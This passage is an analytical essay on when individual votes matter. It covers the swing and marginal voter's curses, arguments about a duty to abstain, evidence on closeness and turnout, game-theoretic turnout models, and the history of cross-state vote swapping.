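Many voters skip some of the contests on their ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) begins with the 1994 Illinois elections, in which 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed state constitutional amendment. At least 31 percent of those who voted for governor therefore left the amendment blank. They had already made most of the effort of voting, which is presumably getting to the polls. They also hadn't grown tired before reaching the amendment, because Illinois puts constitutional amendments first on the ballot.

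A voter who likes neither option may leave a line blank because marking it would feel like an endorsement. In that case s is negative, and it can outweigh pB even when c is close to zero. But many voters probably leave a line blank because they don't know which option is better.

### The swing voter's curse

Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that it can be better for an uninformed person who is already holding a ballot to abstain than to make her best guess, even when voting is free and her guess is probably right. They use "swing voter" to mean someone whose vote decides the result, wherever she lives.

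In a simplified version of their example, two voters both want the better candidate to win. One knows which candidate is better. The other knows only that there is a 90 percent chance it is Adams. A coin toss settles a tie.

| The uninformed voter | If Adams is better (90%) | If Baker is better (10%) | Chance that the worse candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Adams | Adams wins 2–0 | 1–1 tie | 5% |
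| Votes for Baker | 1–1 tie | Baker wins 2–0 | 45% |
| Abstains | Adams wins 1–0 | Baker wins 1–0 | 0% |

If an uninformed voter votes for Adams and he is the better candidate, he would have won without her. Her vote changes the result only when the informed voter has chosen Baker, and in that case she has voted for the worse candidate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare this with the "winner's curse" in auctions. A company that wins an oil lease has learned that every other bidder thought the lease was worth less, so it has probably paid too much.

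When several voters are uninformed, each has a reason to vote against whichever candidate the others choose. If the other uninformed voters all choose Adams, one more uninformed vote matters only when the informed voters support Baker, so it should go to Baker. The same reasoning favors Adams if the others all choose Baker. The uninformed voters can avoid this problem by all abstaining and leaving the decision to the informed voters.

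Real experts make mistakes, so suppose instead that each of the other voters independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, and that our voter has a 60 percent chance.

| Other voters | Better candidate wins if she abstains | Better candidate wins if she votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 83.2% |
| Three | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Two or three, equally likely | 84.8% | 84.0% |

If a voter with a weak opinion joins two others, her vote matters only if they disagree, and then her opinion is better than a coin toss. If she joins three others, her vote matters only if they split 2–1 and she sides with the minority. The majority is right 80 percent of the time in such cases, so turning its win into a tie does more harm than good. If she doesn't know how many others are voting, she should vote only if she is right more than 63 percent of the time.

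Most elections also have partisans, who support one side whatever the facts. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, if Baker has more partisans than Adams, some uninformed voters choose Adams to cancel the imbalance and the rest abstain. Large elections then almost always produce the winner that a fully informed electorate would choose. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports an experiment in which people didn't fully compensate for the curse, but turnout and margins of victory were close to the model's predictions.

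The swing voter's curse does not depend on a vote having only a small chance of deciding the election. If an uninformed vote would help or harm the expected outcome in Oklahoma, it would do the same in Pennsylvania, but a harmful vote does far more expected damage in Pennsylvania because it is more likely to be decisive there.

### When policy follows the margin

Abstaining can also make sense if politicians respond to the size of a victory as well as to who won. A vote for the trailing party changes vote shares more than a vote for the leading party, and the worse party is more likely to be trailing. A voter with no idea which party is better therefore does more harm if she picks the worse one than good if she picks the better one. Herrera and colleagues call this the marginal voter's curse.

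Mistakes are also harder to repair when vote share matters. Suppose the better party has three votes out of five, or 60 percent. One wrong vote lowers its share to 50 percent, and one right vote then raises it only to 57 percent. If only winning mattered, the second vote would cancel the first.

For large electorates, their equations give a cutoff for a voter who wants the better party to do well. If only the margin matters, she should vote if her chance of being right is higher than the better party's expected vote share, v. Otherwise her vote is more likely to be wrong than the average vote, and it pulls the average down. If only winning matters, the cutoff is lower:

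√v / (√v + √(1 − v))

| Better party's expected share | Cutoff if only winning matters | Cutoff if only the margin matters |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 80% |

The marginal voter's curse therefore predicts more abstention. Abstention can also lead to further abstention, because when the worst-informed people drop out, the better party's share rises, and so does the information cutoff for voting. If there are no partisans and only the margin matters, eventually everyone abstains except a tiny, very well-informed minority. Partisans limit this effect because independents have to vote in larger numbers to keep partisans from deciding policy.

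Herrera and colleagues show that, in their model, even a slight response to margins makes people in a large election behave as if only the margin mattered, but that result depends on the coin-toss model's assumptions. They also show that the marginal curse disappears if a party's power depends on its lead as a share of all citizens, including nonvoters. Each vote then has the same effect on either side. They leave open which assumption is closer to real politics.

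Neither curse gives much reason to abstain from a presidential election. If 51 percent of voters choose the better candidate, both cutoffs are within a point of 50 percent. The lower cutoff is also calculated by assuming that voters make independent mistakes at a known rate. If the forecast is uncertain by a few points, the better candidate is about as likely to be one vote behind as one vote ahead, and that cutoff falls almost to 50 percent. The voter still has to decide how much she would trust her own judgment if half the country disagreed with it.

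The swing voter's curse is more useful for thinking about an obscure constitutional amendment or a contest between two unknown judges. Voters there often want much the same thing, few have studied the question, and those who have may well agree. Someone who has never heard of either judge has a good reason to leave that line blank and let the informed voters decide.

### Brennan's duty to abstain

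Jason Brennan treats this advice as a moral duty. He argues that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who vote must do so competently and in good faith, with good grounds for their choice. If they can't, they should abstain. On Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he added that if Gelman's relatively high estimates of p are right, most Americans almost certainly have "a moral duty to abstain from voting".

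The duty grows stronger as p rises because a bad vote does more expected harm. With stakes of $165 billion, a voter so prejudiced that she picks the better candidate only 40 percent of the time costs the public an expected $9,700 by voting in Pennsylvania, but only 33 cents where p is 1 in 100 billion. Her voting would be seriously careless in Pennsylvania but only trivially bad in the safest states.

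The main objection to Brennan is that if one vote has almost no effect, one bad vote does almost no harm, so it is hard to see why anybody has a duty not to cast it. Brennan answers in his book that people should not take part in a harmful collective activity when they could easily stay out of it, even if their own contribution makes no difference.

Julia Maskivker, who defends a duty to vote well, uses a similar principle. She judges an act by the value of the collective activity it contributes to, and good government is an extremely valuable one. Brennan and Freiman object that a person's own impact matters too, the same point Freiman makes with his example of a crew of fence builders.

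Brennan seems to rely on collective effects when they support abstention and on individual effects when they support voting. He can reply that staying home takes no effort, while voting well takes time that people could use to do more good elsewhere. That is a fair reply, but it means the duty to abstain in a safe state is about keeping one's hands clean, since abstaining there has almost no effect on anyone else.

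His claim about "most Americans" is also too strong if it rests on expected harm. Someone who picks the better candidate only half the time causes no expected harm, so her vote is merely useless. In a close election, about half the voters choose the better candidate, so a large majority can't have chosen the worse one. The estimate of p supports a duty to abstain for people whose judgment is worse than chance, but they are the least likely to realise that it applies to them.

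Another objection to poorly informed people abstaining comes from Kevin Elliott, who argues that everyone should vote because representatives neglect, or even exploit, groups that habitually don't. This problem doesn't arise in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, because the uninformed leave the decision to people who want the same things. But in a real election, a poor citizen who abstains may be leaving the decision to richer people who want something else.

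Brennan and Freiman reply that Elliott's goal doesn't require everybody to vote. High earners already vote at higher rates than low earners, so a rich person could make the electorate more representative by abstaining. They add that someone who drives a hundred people to the polls but doesn't vote has done more for turnout than someone who only votes. Both points defeat a universal duty to vote. But the first point is also a reason not to tell badly informed people to abstain, if they come mostly from groups that already vote less.

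### Turnout in swing and safe states

If many people followed the abstention rule, turnout would be higher where p is higher, as it was in 2024. Catalist's *What Happened 2024* (2025) puts turnout at 64 percent of eligible citizens nationally and more than 70 percent in the seven battleground states. National Popular Vote's *Voter turnout is higher in “battleground” states* (2026) reports that battleground turnout exceeded turnout elsewhere by 9 percent in 2008, 16 percent in 2012, and 11 percent in 2016, 2020 and 2024. These are relative differences, so 11 percent means about 7 percentage points.

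A 7-point gap in turnout is small compared with the difference in p, which is at least hundreds of times higher in swing states than in the safest states, and tens of thousands of times higher by some estimates. Some turnout gaps in the other direction are at least as large. According to a map from the Minnesota Secretary of State, turnout in 2024 was 63.9 percent in the swing state of Arizona, but 71.9 percent in Oregon and 73.4 percent in Colorado, both safe states. In Oklahoma, where the presidential race gave people almost no reason to vote, turnout was still 53.5 percent.

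Following the same states over time removes some of these lasting differences. According to Marquette Law School's *Voter Turnout Bucked the National Trend in Wisconsin* (2024), Wisconsin's turnout rose from about 75.0 percent in 2020 to 76.4 percent in 2024, while national turnout fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. ABC News' *Big voter turnout this year benefited Republicans, contradicting conventional political wisdom* reports that six of the seven swing states cast more votes than in 2020, while Illinois cast over 500,000 fewer and Ohio over 300,000 fewer.

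Campaigns, like voters, know which states are close. Semafor's *Democratic turnout plummeted in 2024 but only in safe states* notes that Harris fell further behind Biden's vote in places where voters knew they were unlikely to change the outcome, but neither national campaign spent money on turnout there. Either the voters' knowledge or the lack of spending could explain the drop.

In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout in heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 points, enough to account for most or all of the usual gap between swing and safe states. They compared people in television markets that cross state borders, where both sides see the same advertisements but only the swing-state side gets the full campaign. However, people on the swing-state side also have a higher chance of casting the decisive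 vote (p), so the estimate may include some effect of closeness itself.

Surveys have a similar problem. In American election surveys from 1952 to 2008, Enos and Fowler found that people who expected a close presidential race were 7 points more likely to vote. But these people were also 7 points more likely to have voted in the previous election, which the closeness of the new race can't have caused. After allowing for past voting, age, education and political knowledge, the difference in turnout was 2 points.

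### Experiments on perceived closeness

To change voters' beliefs about a race without changing the race itself, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed some voters a poll that suggested a close election for governor and others a poll that suggested a comfortable lead. People changed their beliefs in the expected direction and greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result. Yet people who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little effect on turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls really changed people's beliefs.

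In November 2010, two candidates for the Massachusetts House of Representatives got exactly 6,587 votes each, and they ran against each other again in a special election in May 2011. For *Pivotality and Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2014) had volunteers telephone registered voters in the three days before the special election. In half the calls, the volunteer simply reminded the voter about the election. In the other half, the volunteer added that the last election had been an exact tie, that one more vote would have changed the result, and that the new race would probably be close too. The final margin was 56 votes.

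| Group | Extra turnout from hearing about the tie | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the call lists | 0.6 points | 0.9 |
| People the callers reached | 1.2 points | 2.9 |
| Reached, and had not known about the election | 5.2 points | 4.3 |
| The same, and had voted in at least three of the last nine elections | 18.5 points | 8.8 |

Only the last result is statistically significant, and it comes from 139 people in a subgroup with an arbitrary cutoff, so it could easily be luck. Enos and Fowler conclude that theories of turnout based on decisive votes are of little practical use. The main estimate is small, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Among the people the callers reached, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in turnout of about 4 points to a rise of about 7.

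The result is also weaker evidence against the theory of selfish voters than it looks. About 8,000 people voted in the special election, so even in a very close race the chance of one vote deciding it was around 1 in 2,000. A resident who expected to gain $100 from the better candidate would have gained an average of 5 cents by voting, which was no reason to change her plans. The experiment does suggest that few people weigh the expected benefit of their vote to all their neighbours, because anyone who did would have had a strong reason to change their plans.

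In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, however, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that messages designed to make an election seem closer did raise turnout. They criticise earlier studies for comparing a message about closeness with a message about something else, which mixes the effect of closeness with the effect of the wording.

### Swiss referendums

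The best evidence that closeness affects turnout comes from Switzerland. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) studies 52 national referendums held between 2001 and 2019. Officials in the canton of Geneva record how many ballots arrive each day, and about 90 percent come by post. The last national poll usually appears 11 days before the vote, when many people still have unreturned ballots at home.

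Before the poll came out, ballots arrived at the same rate whether or not it was going to show a close race. Afterwards, they arrived faster if it had shown a close race. When the losing side's share in the poll was 7.65 points (one standard deviation) higher, turnout among people who had not yet voted rose by about 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Turnout stayed higher until voting ended, so people weren't just voting earlier.

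Campaigning doesn't explain the rise. Newspapers carried more political advertisements after a close poll, but only from the third day, and Switzerland bans political advertising on television and radio. Close polls also had larger effects where local newspapers covered them more.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that American experiments find so little effect because their subjects also hear about the race from many other sources. By election day, people whom researchers told about a close poll may believe much the same as people who weren't told. In Geneva, by contrast, the news reached everyone at once.

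The Swiss effect is real but modest. The average poll in the study gave the losing side 38.4 percent. If forecasts are typically off by 5 points, raising that share to about 46 percent makes a tie roughly 11 times as likely, and turnout rose by about 1.2 points over three days. Voting is also unusually cheap in Geneva, where the canton has paid the postage since 2003, so a small incentive may be enough to get many people to vote.

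It isn't clear that close polls raised turnout because people calculated their chance of casting the deciding vote. Across Switzerland, close polls raised turnout more in municipalities that favoured the trailing side. One added vote is about as likely to be decisive for either side, so people who only weighed that chance and the benefit of winning against the effort of voting would have responded equally in both kinds of municipality.

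## What follows if many voters reason alike

People who stay home, or who vote for a minor party in a safe state, are often asked, "What if everyone did that?" The person asking may be predicting that the choice would stop making sense if it spread, claiming that one person's choice is evidence of what similar people will do, or arguing that people should follow only rules that would work if everybody followed them.

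### Turnout as a game

If nobody else voted, a single ballot would decide the election. As people drop out, the probability p that one vote is decisive rises, and eventually voting is worthwhile again even for someone selfish. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, therefore call it a logical fallacy to calculate p as if everyone votes and then conclude that nobody should. A theory of turnout has to explain p and people's decisions together because each depends on the other.

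Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. Suppose an election has two eligible voters, one who supports Adams and one who supports Baker. Each values her candidate's victory at $100, voting costs $30, and a coin toss settles a tie. The table gives the Adams supporter's average gain first.

| | Baker's supporter votes | Baker's supporter stays at home |
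|---|---|---|
| Adams's supporter votes | $20, $20 | $70, $0 |
| Adams's supporter stays at home | $0, $70 | $50, $50 |

Each of them does better by voting, whatever the other does. Both therefore vote and get $20 each, although they would have had $50 each if both had stayed at home. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

Now suppose that both voters support Adams and Baker has no supporters. One vote is enough to win, so each would like the other to make the trip. A person who votes gets $70. A person who stays home gets $100 if the other votes and $50 if not. In two of the equilibria, one person votes and the other doesn't. In a third, each votes with 40 percent probability, which makes staying home worth $70 on average, the same as voting.

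Large elections combine both games, because each voter has opponents to beat and allies whose votes might make hers unnecessary. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that when everyone knows how many people are on each side, large electorates have only two kinds of equilibrium. Either almost nobody votes, or turnout is about twice the minority's share of the electorate.

Suppose 4 million people support Adams and 6 million support Baker, with the same $100 prize and $30 cost. In one high-turnout equilibrium, 4 million particular supporters of Baker vote and the other 2 million stay home. Each Adams supporter is almost certain to vote, and there is a 60 percent chance that all the others on her side do. Her vote therefore has a 60 percent chance of turning a defeat into a tie. A tie is worth $50, so her vote is worth $30, exactly what it costs. Turnout is 80 percent, even though voting costs nearly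 a third of the prize.

High turnout is therefore possible among people who care only about winning. But in this example they need to know the exact size of each side and which of Baker's supporters will vote. Palfrey and Rosenthal found 11 equilibria for a single cost of voting, even with three voters on each side. People cannot work out from the theory which equilibrium the others are following.

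The high turnout disappears under more realistic assumptions. *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1985) assumes that people are unsure of one another's preferences and costs. In a large electorate, people then vote only if voting costs them almost nothing or if the satisfaction they get from it outweighs the cost.

A rough calculation shows how few selfish people could end up voting. Suppose 240 million Americans can vote in a single national contest. Electing the better candidate is worth $500 to each of them, their costs of voting are spread evenly between $0 and $60, and the forecast is tied, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If everyone is selfish, turnout settles at about 126,000, or one person in 1,900. Each vote then has a 1 in 16,000 chance of deciding the election and is worth about 3 cents, so only people whose costs are lower than that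 vote. Voting does become worthwhile again as others abstain, as predicted, but for selfish voters this happens only after nearly everyone else has stopped.

Concern for others changes the result. If the same people valued a stranger's dollar at 10 cents, a vote would be worth about $550 to each of them even if all 240 million voted, so they would all vote. In the formal model in *Altruism and Voting*, altruism and uncertainty about the overall vote together produce significant turnout in electorates of any size. Myatt's *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (2015) also finds substantial turnout under reasonable conditions when the candidates' popularity is uncertain. Pogorelskiy's *Correlated Equilibria in Voter Turnout Games* (2014) shows that communication can restore high turnout by helping people coordinate.

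The same feedback limits how many voters should follow advice to abstain. The voter in the earlier example, who valued a dollar to someone else at 10 cents, should stay at home if p is below 1 in 660 million. If p is 1 in a billion where she lives, and supporters of both parties stay at home at equal rates, she should vote only once turnout has fallen by about a third. If mainly the favourite's supporters stay at home, she should vote after a smaller fall, because the favourite's lead shrinks too.

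### How many defectors a safe state can absorb

Third-party voting in a safe state has a similar limit. A voter can check it by comparing the likely number of defectors with the favourite's lead. The hypothetical safe state used earlier had 7 million voters and an expected split of 58 to 42. The next table shows what happens if some of the favourite's supporters switch to minor candidates and the rest of the forecast stays the same. The last column again assumes public stakes of $165 billion.

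| Votes the favourite loses | Expected lead | p | Break-even value of a third-party vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 points | 1 in 4 billion | $41 |
| 140,000 (2%) | 14 points | 1 in 670 million | $250 |
| 350,000 (5%) | 11 points | 1 in 78 million | $2,100 |
| 700,000 (10%) | 6 points | 1 in 6.6 million | $25,000 |
| 1,120,000 (16%) | 0 points | 1 in 2.4 million | $69,000 |

The state stops being safe somewhere between 350,000 and 700,000 defectors, well before the favourite is likely to lose it. Defections on that scale would be extraordinary, since even Nader's 6.4 percent in Massachusetts in 2000 would have left a 16-point favourite about 10 points ahead. A state that starts with a 10-point lead stops being safe after far fewer defections. If that lead shrinks by 4 points, p rises from 1 in 42 million to 1 in 6.6 million.

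The table also assumes that every defector would otherwise have voted for the favourite. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked voters who supported a third-party candidate, or leaned towards nobody, to choose between the major candidates. Harris got 36 percent, Trump got 35 percent, and about three in ten declined to answer. If defectors in the invented state split the same way, 700,000 of them would change the lead by only 7,000 votes. Minor-party supporters in a heavily Democratic state probably lean more towards the Democrats, so the true effect would be between that figure and the table's.

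Polls already include most of the people who reason alike, so a voter considering a minor candidate doesn't have to guess how many others will do the same. If minor candidates are at 3 percent and the favourite still leads by 16 points, that lead already reflects those defections. She would badly misjudge the race only if several hundred thousand people made the same decision after the last poll.

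### One person's choice as evidence

Someone might accept that her ballot adds only one vote and still feel that more depends on her decision, because if she votes, people like her probably will too. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it.

In Quattrone and Tversky's first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary of the paper, the experimenters had described two types of heart, one linked to more illness and earlier death. They told half the students that people with a healthy heart tolerate cold better after exercise, and the other half the opposite. The students tended to change how long they endured the cold to match what they had been told about a healthy heart, although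 keeping an arm in cold water can't change the heart.

In the second experiment, people imagined that they supported Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. Some read that the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents were evenly split, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. In both stories, one more vote adds the same amount to Party A's total. But people who read the second story were more willing to vote, and more inclined to connect their own decision with what Party A's other supporters would do. Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion. A fair criticism, made in Wikisum's summary, is that people may not behave in real life as they say they would on a hypothetical questionnaire.

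Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is a mistake. According to causal decision theory, a person should judge an act by what it would cause, while according to evidential decision theory, she should judge it by what she should expect to happen, given that she does it. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they can differ when her choice is a sign of other people's choices.

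Suppose m people resemble a voter, and each one's probability of voting is higher by r if she votes. She counts one extra vote under causal decision theory and 1 + rm under evidential decision theory. If 100,000 Pennsylvanians resemble her and r is 0.1 percentage points, her decision to vote is evidence of 100 other votes. The chance that these 101 votes decide the election is about 1 in 34,000, compared with 1 in 3.4 million for hers alone.

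This changes her decision less than it seems to. If she is selfish and would gain $500, the 101 votes are worth only 1.5 cents. If she cares about everyone, they are worth 101 times as much as one vote, but they also take 101 trips to the polls, so the benefit per trip is the same as before. Her choice between Adams and Clark doesn't change, because 101 votes for Clark send about 101 times as strong a signal. The evidence matters mainly to someone who counts the benefits to everybody but only her own trip to the polls.

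The LessWrong post *On voting for third parties* makes a related argument from timeless decision theory, under which a person should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. People whose choices are linked to hers probably share her politics, so together they may have a real chance of changing the result. The post concludes that she should vote for a major candidate. But one commenter was willing to vote for a third party even if his vote mattered, and more so if many similar people would do the same. Another thought the argument looked like magical thinking, because silently changing his own vote would not change anyone else's in that election.

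A third commenter asked whether the linked group includes only people who have noticed the link and act on it, in which case it has hardly any members. Neyman makes the same point about campaign donations, arguing that a decision that depends on which decision theory is correct probably isn't correlated with many other people's decisions. Someone replied to the commenter that few people know the theory but many ask "What if everyone failed to vote?" That is true, but most people who share a voter's politics decide from habit or duty. She can infer very little about their decisions from the conclusion she reaches after studying decision theory, so r is probably close to zero.

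### A rule for everyone

In the comments on *A new argument for estimating the probability*, a reader called David argued that voting must be rational, because otherwise all the rational people would stay at home and the result would be worse. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which he thinks rational prisoners should cooperate. Andrew Gelman replied that his model is about a particular voter in a particular election. He said he had no idea whether democracy would work if everybody voted, "since this never happens".

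David ignores the feedback in the turnout games. If enough rational people stayed at home, p would rise and some of them would have good reason to vote. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is also awkward for him, because in the two-person game between opponents, both cooperate by staying at home.

His argument is more persuasive as a moral one. Rule utilitarians believe that people should follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, even when breaking it once would do no harm. The economist John Harsanyi defended this view and used voting to illustrate its advantage. Suppose a million people support an important measure and 800,000 opponents are certain to vote. If each supporter votes only when she expects to be decisive, most may stay at home, in which case the measure fails. If they all follow the rule "vote", it passes easily.

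Under that rule, almost 200,000 more people vote than the measure needs. Under a less demanding rule, each supporter would vote with a probability of 80.2 percent. About 802,000 would turn out, give or take 400, so the measure would almost certainly pass and about 198,000 people could stay home. The best rule for everyone can therefore allow some people to abstain.

It can also let some of them vote for a third party. If all of Adams's supporters voted for minor candidates, Baker would win the swing states. If none did, minor parties would lose whatever those votes could achieve in states where the risk of changing the winner is tiny. The rule "vote third party where it is safe" avoids both problems, as long as people consider how many others will follow it. If all 4.06 million of the favourite's supporters in the invented state followed it, they would lose the state they had considered safe.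 If a tenth of them did, the minor candidates would gain 406,000 votes and the favourite would still lead by about 10 points.

The rule gives permission only to people who prefer a minor candidate. In recent elections they have been a few percent of voters, so no one has to organise a lottery to keep the number that low. A Green in Massachusetts can therefore answer "What if everyone did that?" by saying that she would be happy for everyone in her position to do the same, and that she would change her vote if polls showed the state becoming close.

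Under rule utilitarianism, a voter should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. That rule may still be a poor guide if most people won't follow it, and her following it doesn't make them do so. In an example like Harsanyi's, a supporter who knows that only half of the million supporters will vote achieves nothing by joining them.

### What a bloc of votes is worth

Authors and campaigns have more reason than individual voters to ask what happens if everyone does the same, because many people may follow their advice. When Walter Block told swing-state Libertarians to vote for Trump, each reader controlled one vote, but Block could change the vote of every reader he persuaded by publishing his advice.

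A modest number of votes, k, is about k times as likely as a single vote to change the result. If an article persuades 1,000 Libertarians in Pennsylvania to support Trump, the chance that it decides the presidency is about 1 in 3,400. With stakes of $165 billion, the article's expected benefit to the public is $48.5 million if Trump is the better candidate, and its expected harm is the same if he isn't. An author therefore has much more reason than any one reader to check which candidate is better.

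The simple multiplication fails when k approaches the typical error in the forecast. If a state's race is even and the forecast of the lead has a standard deviation of σ votes, k extra votes raise a candidate's chance of carrying it by

Φ(k/σ) − ½ ≈ 0.4k/σ for small k

Here Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. In Pennsylvania in the summer of 2024, σ was about 360,000 votes.

| Extra votes | Gain by simple multiplication | Actual gain in the chance of carrying the state |
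|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 points | 0.11 points |
| 68,000 | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 360,000 | 40 points | 34 points |
| 720,000 | 80 points | 48 points |

Later votes are worth less than earlier ones once a candidate is likely to win, but more when the candidate is far behind. In the invented safe state, 448,000 extra votes would raise the trailing candidate's chance of winning from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, about three and a half times what simple multiplication predicts. A campaign that could move that many votes might sensibly compete in a state where a single voter has almost no influence.

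### Swapping votes between states

Two voters can also gain by coordinating across state lines. Suppose a Pennsylvanian wants to vote Green but prefers Harris to Trump, and a Californian plans to vote for Harris. They agree to swap, so the Pennsylvanian votes for Harris and the Californian votes Green. Both parties' national totals stay the same, but Harris gains a vote where p is 1 in 3.4 million and loses one where it is perhaps 1 in a billion. The Pennsylvanian gives up the satisfaction of voting Green herself, but her party still gets a vote towards the 5 percent threshold for federal funding.

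Vote swapping became popular in 2000, after the law professor Jamie Raskin promoted it in the online magazine Slate. Judge Raymond Fisher (2007), in *Porter v. Bowen*, describes two of the websites that followed. Voteswap2000.com put Nader supporters in swing states in touch by email with Gore supporters in safe ones. It turned away Californians because it counted their state as leaning towards Gore rather than safe. It matched 5,041 people, though nobody knows how many kept their promises. Votexchange2000.com offered the same service to supporters of any third party.

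Four days after voteswap2000.com opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution for brokering the exchange of votes. Both sites shut down their matching systems, and their founders sued. Almost seven years later, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Jones had violated their right to free speech. Judge Fisher, who wrote the opinion, distinguished swapping from vote buying because nobody makes a private profit. A swapper can gain only "a marginally higher probability" of the result she wants. California had a real interest in preventing fraud, but it had no evidence of any and had not shown that it needed to shut the systems down completely.

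The full court declined to rehear the case, over the objections of three judges. Kleinfeld (2008), writing their dissent in *Porter v. Jones*, argues that a promise is a thing of value, so exchanging promises to vote is buying votes. He also objects that swapping effectively lets people vote in other states, although the Constitution has each state choose its own electors. Swaps do have that effect, by design, but the Pennsylvanian still casts her own secret ballot and can ignore the agreement. The law remains unsettled in most of the country. Law professor Michael Morley, quoted by Bose and Afreen (2024) in the news site Votebeat, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question and could reject the Ninth Circuit's view.

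Because the ballot is secret, neither partner can also check whether the other has kept her word. The Californian has little reason to cheat, because an extra vote for Harris there is very unlikely to affect the result. The Pennsylvanian has more reason, since she could vote Green herself and collect a second Green vote from her partner. Harris would then lose a vote in California and gain none in Pennsylvania, which would barely reduce her chances of winning. *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*, by a volunteer for the 2016 site Make Mine Count, reports finding one apparent Trump supporter acting in bad faith in a sample of 100 users' messages, but such a sample would not reveal a competent cheat.

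A swap may not change a vote, because someone willing to swap might have voted for the major candidate anyway. Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, studied 4,500 third-party supporters in battleground states who had signed up with TrumpTraders.org in 2016. The site withheld a partner from 500 of them, chosen at random, and tried to match the rest. Afterwards, 57 percent of those it tried to match said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 25 percent of the others. Coppock had expected a small effect, but the difference was 32 points, with a standard error of 8.

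That effect is large, but the data are weak. Only 218 people answered the survey, and if both groups answered at the same rate, only about 24 of them were in the group without partners. Respondents also reported their own votes, and those who had promised to vote for Clinton may not have wanted to admit breaking their word. Only 54 percent of respondents thought people on such sites could be trusted, so some had apparently signed up despite their doubts.

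According to the volunteer's account of Make Mine Count, about 600 of the 2,319 people who created accounts found a match, and the site produced an estimated 132 votes for Clinton in the states it treated as competitive. Adding up the chances for each state, those votes had about a 1 in 210,000 chance of changing who became president, or about 1 in 280,000 if a quarter of those voters would have chosen Clinton anyway, as in Coppock's group without partners. That is still a lot of influence for 50 to 90 hours of work and $1,310. Trump Traders was much larger, and Fortune (2016) quotes its co-founder as saying that it had matched 40,000 voters by the day before the election.

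In 2024 a group called Swap Your Vote offered better terms to progressives angry about Harris's position on the war in Gaza: each swing-state vote for Harris earned two protest votes in safe states (The Intercept, 2024). Some people asked their partners to write in "No genocide" instead of voting for a minor candidate. The organisers told Votebeat that they had matched about 15,000 people, so roughly 5,000 were swing-state voters. If all of them had switched to Harris because of the swap, the chance of changing who won the presidency would have been about 1 in 1,200, based on the summer forecast. With an effect the size of Coppock's, it would have been closer to 1 in 4,000.

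One participant, a Michigan pastor named Michael Mulberry, voted for Harris and trusted his partner to cast a protest vote for him. He told Bose and Afreen that he was disappointed on both counts, because Trump won Michigan and the Greens again fell short of 5 percent nationally. The site got going only about two weeks before election day, so some of the people another participant invited to swap had already voted.
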